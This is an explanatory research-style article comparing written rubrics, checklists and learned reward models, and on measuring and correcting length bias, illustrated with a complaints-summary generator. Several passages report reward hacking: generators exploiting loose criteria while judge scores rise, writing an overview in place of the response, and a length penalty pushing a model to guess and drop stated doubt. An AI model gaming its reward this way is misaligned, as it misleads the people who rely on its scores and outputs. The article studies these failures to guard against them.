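- *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested models on subjective preferences between pieces of writing. Reward models averaged 58.2% and prompted judges 53.9%. On English texts, the best reward model reached 81.8% and the best judge 68.7%. This reward model reasons in writing before it decides, so the harm from reasoning in *LitBench* isn't a general rule.
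- *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports 63.2% on the same benchmark for a system that writes a rubric and then judges with it, so rubrics can beat the average reward model, though not the best one.

A reward model also has to learn from the right choices, and a complaints team that downloads one gets the preferences of whoever labelled its data. In *From Coarse to Fine* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained for a particular set of writing tasks scored 78.0 on the measure that best separated the models. A prompted judge ten times its size scored 78.7, human annotators scored 79.4, and two popular general-purpose reward models scored 32.9 and 45.3.

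### Checklists against reward models

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) compares the two approaches most directly. The researchers had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write two responses to each user request in a large set, and varied only how they chose the better response.

In the checklist method, a 72-billion-parameter model listed the ways that several responses of varying quality could fail, then turned these into weighted yes/no questions. It then scored each response from 0 to 100 on every question, and code checked any requirement it could verify exactly. The researchers compared this method with two highly rated reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, and with the same 72-billion-parameter model judging without a checklist. For each method, they kept the 40% of pairs in which the responses differed most and trained the generator on them with DPO.

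| Source of the preferences | IFEval | InFoBench | FollowBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 72.5 | 78.1 | 71.4 | 51.3 | 36.2 |
| Skywork reward model | 68.0 | 82.0 | 69.5 | 55.1 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM reward model | 70.2 | 83.5 | 70.4 | 50.8 | 38.1 |
| Judge without a checklist | 68.9 | 76.1 | 70.3 | 51.0 | 33.4 |
| Judge with a checklist | 72.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 | 37.1 |

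The first three benchmarks test whether a response meets explicit requirements, and the last two measure win rates on general requests. The IFEval column shows scores on that benchmark's strictest measure, where the checklists made almost no difference, but they added 2.3 points on a more lenient measure.

Only the checklists caused no loss on any benchmark. Skywork did slightly better on Arena-Hard and much better on AlpacaEval, even after adjusting for length, but it made the generator worse at following precise instructions. The judge without a checklist didn't improve results on any of the five benchmarks, so the gains came from the checklists and not simply from using a large model as the judge.

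Yet both reward models predicted recorded preferences better than the checklists did on most of RewardBench, an older benchmark. On its safety questions, for instance, Skywork scored 93.0% and the checklists 71.4%. A scorer can therefore predict people's choices well and still work poorly for training. One example from the study suggests why. Two responses to a request for a sentence containing "dense" were fine, and the checklist judge scored them 97.3 and 96.6. Skywork gave them 33.1 and 8.0, so training on its scores would have made the generator avoid a good sentence.

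These results don't fully support the title's claim. Three of the five benchmarks consist of requirements that are easy to put in a checklist. The reward models were also smaller than the checklist judge and had learned from other people's choices about other prompts. None was trained on the task at hand, and such training made the difference in *LitBench*. Checklist grading also took a lot of compute, about four days on eight high-end GPUs. Scoring each question fewer times could cut this by more than half, with some loss of quality.

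### Choosing between the two routes

| | Written criteria | Preference learning |
|---|---|---|
| Data needed | A few dozen graded outputs to find the criteria, and more labels to test the judge | Usually thousands of comparisons |
| Accuracy | Better on explicit requirements | Better on matters of taste, if the choices come from the right people |
| Readability | Anyone can read the rubric | Nobody can read the score |
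| Correction | Edit a line and test again | Change or add choices and train again |
| Exploitation | The generator exploits loose or missing criteria and the judge's mistakes | The generator exploits errors that nobody has listed |

Learning from preferences can take less data than it seems to, because criteria induction can turn a few dozen choices into a rubric. Learned preferences are harder to read and correct than written criteria, but both are possible to some extent. Movva and colleagues put some learned preferences into words and reversed an unwanted one.

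Neither route clearly resists exploitation better. Yang and colleagues saw quality decline under rubric rewards while the training judge's scores kept rising, the same pattern that Gao and colleagues found with reward models. In early versions of the checklist study, the generator sometimes wrote an overview of a response instead of the response itself. The researchers could see the problem and added a requirement to address the request directly.

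A mixture can cover some of the weaknesses of each route. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, combine a rubric score *s*ᵣ, the share of code checks passed *s*_c, and a judge's overall impression *s*_g, all between 0 and 1:

$$R = \frac{s_r + s_c + \alpha s_g}{2 + \alpha}$$

They include the overall impression because a judge that scores each criterion separately can miss how the criteria trade off. With α at 1, a summary that earns 5/6 on the rubric, passes its length check and gets 0.6 for overall impression scores 0.81.

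On RewardBench 2, this mixture raised a Qwen judge's score from 80.0% to 85.1%, just above the 84.1% of a leading reward model trained on preferences. The mixture was better at judging precise instructions (71.0% against 66.2%), but the reward model was much better at recognising answers that stay on topic (98.4% against 82.7%). The reward model also scored higher on a second benchmark (92.8% against 91.1%). Weng and colleagues used no human preferences, so a team could probably improve on these results by replacing the overall impression with a reward model trained on its own users' choices.

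Adding a rubric to a trained reward model doesn't always make it more accurate. *C2* (2026) found that a reward model's accuracy fell when it used rubrics it had generated. Training with both helpful and misleading rubrics raised its accuracy on one benchmark by 6.5 points over the version without rubrics.

Written criteria are the better choice when people can explain most of what they want, when labels are scarce, when the standard is likely to change, or when the team must explain why an output failed. Preference learning is better when quality is largely a matter of taste and the team already has thousands of relevant choices or can collect them cheaply. The people choosing should also want much the same thing, or the model should take each person's identity as an input.

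The complaints desk fits the first description. At three minutes each, even 2,000 comparisons would take the manager 100 hours, twice the time needed to edit 300 summaries. The manager can also name the most important requirements, such as the request and the deadline.

But the manager may keep preferring some summaries over others when all of them pass every criterion, and criteria induction may not reveal why. The team could then train a reward model on those choices and use it only to pick the best of a few summaries that have passed the rubric. A summary that omits the refund would still fail the rubric, and with only a few candidates, the reward model's errors would be less likely to change the result.

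## Setting the right length

When two summaries both pass the rubric, the most obvious remaining difference is often their length. The complaints team already has an 80-word limit, which a program can check exactly. The limit is based on the minute the manager has for each thread, but it doesn't determine how long each thread's summary should be.

### When a longer answer is better

The right length depends on the request, the reader and how much there is to say. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) argues that many requests leave the expected length ill-defined, and "summarise this thread" is one of them. A summary of a thread about one double charge may need only 15 words. If the thread covers two faults, three promised deadlines and a customer's threat to contact the regulator, the summary may need 95. An investigator would want a full page on either thread.

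Longer answers also tend to contain more, so it can be reasonable to prefer them. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed about 137,000 votes on Compar:IA, a French government website where visitors compare two anonymous chatbots. After accounting for the chatbot, formatting and vocabulary, it found that an answer one standard deviation longer had 8.3% higher odds of winning, which would raise a 50% chance to 52%. The odds were 44.6% higher among short answers, but only 6.3% higher among long ones. This pattern would make sense if short answers often leave out something useful, though the votes can't show people's reasons.

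Length bias is a preference for a certain length whatever the quality. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Penalizing Length*, define it for outputs that all have the same true quality θ. If $\hat\theta$ is the score that a judge or metric gives, the bias at length ℓ is

$$\text{Bias}(\ell) = \mathbb{E}[\hat\theta \mid \ell] - \theta$$

A scorer without length bias gives these outputs the same average score at every length.

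The complaints team can test its judge for length bias by making two longer versions of a 40-word summary that gives the refund and the Friday deadline. One adds three staff apologies, and the other adds the customer's threat to contact the regulator. If the judge scores the version with the threat higher than the original, it is rewarding content. If it also scores the version with the apologies higher, it has a length bias.

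### Scorers that err with length

Length bias can go in either direction. Zhang and colleagues studied metrics that score a translation without a reference. Some were trained on human grades, and others were language models prompted to list errors. In their first experiment, they used professional translations from English into ten languages and treated these as error-free. They took the first five segments of each document, each one or two sentences long, and scored the first alone, then the first two together, and so on up to all five.

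All six metrics scored the five-segment passages lower than the single segments in every language. The average drops ranged from 1.5 to 13.5 points on a 100-point scale where a minor error lowers the score by 4 points. The smallest drops could reflect real errors, since a longer passage has more chances to contain one, but the largest are hard to explain that way.

The second experiment kept the source text the same and varied only the wording. A language model rephrased translations, and two professional annotators per language checked the pairs without being told which version was meant to be shorter. This left 1,759 pairs that both annotators considered equal in quality. The three learned metrics favoured the shorter version in 50% to 60% of cases on average, depending on the metric and the direction of translation. Two small open models showed almost no preference, and Gemini-2.5-Flash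 chose the longer version in nearly 60% of cases.

MetricX-24, a learned metric, penalizes long passages. Zhang and colleagues traced this bias to its training data, which had few long, error-free translations. Larger versions were no better. Training the metric to predict errors per unit of length instead of total errors reduced the bias on passages of more than three segments.

A complaints judge could penalise long summaries for a similar reason. Suppose it wrongly flags 2% of accurate statements as unsupported by the thread. An accurate summary with three statements would pass that criterion 94% of the time, but one with eight would pass 85% of the time. The team should compare how often the judge wrongly fails short and long summaries before assuming that it favours long ones.

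### Limits, ranges and content

A fixed word limit works when the request states one or the display has limited space. At the complaints desk, it would accept an 80-word summary of the double charge even if 60 of the words were apologies, and reject the 95-word summary of the complicated thread, which needs the length. If training rejects every summary over the limit, the generator can pass by leaving out one of the thread's three deadlines.

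The team could instead base the range on summaries the manager has approved. If the middle 90% of them have between 30 and 85 words, code could flag any summary outside that range. But this would also flag one in ten approved summaries, so the range works better as a warning than as a pass/fail rule.

The range also reflects which summaries the manager happened to see. If the generator always wrote 60 to 80 words, the approved summaries will have 60 to 80 words even if the manager would have preferred 40. The team should check whether the rejected summaries had the same lengths. If they did, the range is weak evidence of quality. It would help to show the manager shorter and longer versions of some summaries, and to set separate ranges for threads with one open request and threads with several.

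A criterion about content comes closer to what the manager wants. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), a study of the judge in the Arena-Hard benchmark, includes a prompt that defines a concise answer as "clear and not verbose or excessive". The same prompt tells the judge to identify missing important information. For the complaints desk, these should be two separate criteria:

- The summary leaves out nothing that could change what the manager does next.
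- Every sentence could change what the manager does next.

These allow 15 words for one thread and 95 for another. Their weakness is that the judge has to guess what would change the manager's decision. Judges may also detect missing content more easily than excess, as Gemini-3-Flash did in the *Autorubric* tests. The team can check for this by adding a needless sentence to some approved summaries and deleting a necessary one from others. If the judge misses the additions, a generous word limit, perhaps 120, would at least catch the longest summaries.

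### Comparing outputs as if they had equal length

A team comparing two generators can also leave the outputs alone and correct the result for length. The best-known early example is AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions on which a judge compares a model's answers with a fixed baseline model's. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that length could easily distort the results. One version of GPT-4 won 22.9% of comparisons when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

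They fitted a logistic regression to the judge's choices. If *p* is the probability that model *m* beats baseline *b* on instruction *x*, then

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = (\theta_m - \theta_b) + \phi\,\tanh\left(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x$$

The first term is the general difference between the models. The second is the effect of length, where *s* is the standard deviation of the length differences and tanh makes the effect level off when one answer is much longer than the other. The third adjusts for the instruction's difficulty. To estimate the win rate at equal length, Dubois and colleagues set the second term to zero and average the resulting probabilities over all instructions.

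Suppose a new version of the complaints generator writes longer summaries and wins 60% of comparisons with the old version. Ignoring differences between threads, its log-odds of winning are ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. If the length difference accounts for 0.50 of this, −0.09 remains, and the win rate at equal length is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{0.09}} \approx 48\%$$

The raw result favours the new version, but the corrected one very slightly favours the old.

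On AlpacaEval, the correction narrowed GPT-4's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote, from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, though the increase was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.07). Voters also tend to prefer longer answers, so the judge had probably favoured length even more than they did.

Later leaderboards include answer length as a variable in the Bradley-Terry model that ranks the competitors. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced this for Chatbot Arena, using the difference between two answers' lengths divided by their sum. The length coefficient was 0.249, so an answer longer by one standard deviation on this measure would win about 56% of otherwise even contests. The coefficients for headings, lists and bold type were all about 0.03 or less. According to *RSI Arena* (2026), the corrected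 ranking has been Chatbot Arena's default since May 2025. *RSI Arena* estimated length coefficients of 0.169 and 0.394 from two rounds of its own votes, so a team should estimate the effect from its own comparisons instead of using a published figure.

Arena-Hard-v2, a current benchmark judged by a model, also corrects scores for length, but without rerunning the judge. Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, used it to check a model they had trained for quality alone, whose answers had grown longer. The correction lowered that model's score on difficult prompts from 21.0 to 16.6, while the untrained model's score fell only from 15.6 to 15.0. Most of the apparent improvement on those prompts was therefore associated with length.

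### Does the correction remove deserved credit?

Subtracting the part of a win associated with length can also remove credit for useful content. Suppose the new complaints generator wins because it gives the promised deadline, which takes about ten extra words. The regression has a term for length but none for deadlines, so it may attribute part of the win to length and subtract it.

LMSYS acknowledged that length and substance may be correlated. Zilinskas and colleagues tested whether correcting the Compar:IA votes brought the ranking closer to seven benchmarks of capability. Their full correction, which covered length, formatting and language, moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places. The corrected ranking agreed less with six of the seven benchmarks than the raw ranking did. For example, its correlation with the Epoch Capabilities Index was 0.635, compared with 0.717 for the raw ranking.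 Several of these comparisons involved only ten to 17 models, and the correction covered more than length, so this is weak evidence that correcting for length does harm. But it doesn't support the idea that a corrected ranking is closer to true quality. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both rankings.

The correction can also remove credit for being brief. The manager has good reason to prefer a new version that gives the same facts in half the words, but a comparison "at equal length" would not count that advantage.

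The complaints team can test for length bias more clearly by looking at pairs in which both summaries pass the same criteria. If the judge still chooses the longer summary but the manager doesn't, the judge probably has a length bias. If longer summaries win only when they pass an extra criterion, there may be nothing to correct.

Developers can also exploit a corrected score. Dubois and colleagues cut a model's answers down to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and similar in length. The regression then attributed the losses to length, and the win rate rose from 3.7% to 25.9%. Limiting the size of the length coefficient reduced this to 12.2%. Even without this manipulation, *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* found that one model's corrected win rate ranged from 23% to 29% depending on the length it was told to write.

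### What a length penalty did in training

A team can also put length into the reward. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO. From the reward model's score for each answer, they subtracted a penalty for its length in tokens, *n*:

$$r = r_{\text{model}} - \lambda\,\frac{n}{100}$$

They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and trained four models at each value. The answers got shorter, as intended, but other things changed too.

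| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 170 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open factual questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Average confidence the model stated | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Chance that a correct answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.72 | 0.65 |

Accuracy and confidence stayed the same after training without the penalty, so the penalty caused the changes. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions stayed the same even with the penalty, so a team that tested only those questions would have missed the damage.

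Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, meaning that correcting one bias pushes the generator towards another. Expressing doubt takes extra words, and reward models already tend to score it lower, so a length penalty gives the generator a second reason to leave it out. At the complaints desk, "She wants a refund" is four words and "The thread doesn't make clear what she wants" is eight, so a length penalty could teach the generator to guess.

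The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't fully establish it. Confidence rose by only 0.04 while accuracy fell by 0.15, so overconfidence may be a side effect and not the reason for the wrong answers. The result also comes from one small model and one reward model.

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed collection of answers. Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no such check can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the bias elsewhere or goes too far, even if the true quality of every answer in the collection is known. They construct cases where the reward model, correction and test answers are the same and only the generator's starting point differs, yet the outcomes range from success to harm. This happens because training leads the generator to write new kinds of answers that aren't in the collection.

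A test of a published correction shows the same gap. The correction reduced the average strength of the correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across a whole set of answers. But among answers to the same prompt, four leading reward models then favoured shorter ones, and in three of them this preference was stronger than their original length preference. Lamparth and colleagues also reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases and found that none reported enough to show the bias had been removed rather than shifted elsewhere. They recommend using the corrected reward to train a generator or select its outputs, with at least two different starting models, and then measuring length, confidence, agreement with the user and correctness together.

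### Letting quality decide first

Weng and colleagues' method, QGLAS, rewards brevity only among the better outputs in a group. It calculates each output's advantage, which is its reward minus the group's average, from quality alone. It then adds a bonus to outputs that have a positive advantage and are shorter than the average length of all outputs with a positive advantage. The bonus is larger when these better outputs are close in quality. This avoids a problem in GRPO and similar methods, where a length penalty can change an output's advantage from negative to positive.

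Suppose the generator writes four summaries of a thread. The table compares a penalty of 0.005 per word with QGLAS at the paper's main settings.

| Summary | Words | Quality | Advantage from quality | With the penalty | With QGLAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 0.9 | +0.20 | +0.05 | +0.20 |
| B | 40 | 0.8 | +0.10 | +0.15 | +0.21 |
| C | 20 | 0.6 | −0.10 | +0.05 | −0.10 |
| D | 60 | 0.5 | −0.20 | −0.25 | −0.20 |

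C is short because it leaves out the deadline. Under the penalty, training would make summaries like C more likely. QGLAS still discourages C, and it rewards B slightly more than A because B is nearly as good at half the length.

Weng and colleagues trained two models on 13,000 open-ended prompts and compared QGLAS with two earlier methods, GR³ and GRLC, that adjust the reward itself. All three shortened outputs by about a third compared with training for quality alone. QGLAS kept 102% of the quality gain from that training on one model and 98% on the other, while the earlier methods kept 68% to 76%. On three benchmarks, QGLAS did best of the three methods with both models. When a rubric-based judge supplied the reward, as at the complaints desk, QGLAS kept 99% of the gain with outputs 28% shorter.

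Sign changes in the advantages explain part of the difference. On stored outputs with graded scores, GR³ reversed 11.7% of the advantages, compared with 0.3% when the researchers converted the scores to pass or fail. Cancelling the reversed advantages during training let GR³ keep 86.8% of the gain instead of 75.5%. Adapting the size of the bonus also helped, since QGLAS kept only 82% with a fixed bonus. Stronger settings also reduced quality, and QGLAS kept 74% of the gain at 46% compression.

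These lengths include both the models' reasoning and their final answers, so the text a manager would read could shrink by more or less than the totals do. Like other methods that compare outputs within a group, QGLAS can reward a summary that leaves out the customer's request if the others in the group do too, so the team would still need the gate.

Weng and colleagues measured quality and length but not confidence, so their results don't rule out the kind of substitution Lamparth and colleagues found. Before the complaints team adopts any reward for brevity, it should set aside some threads in which the customer never says what they want. If the trained generator's summaries of those threads are shorter because they name a request the customer never made, the team should remove the reward.
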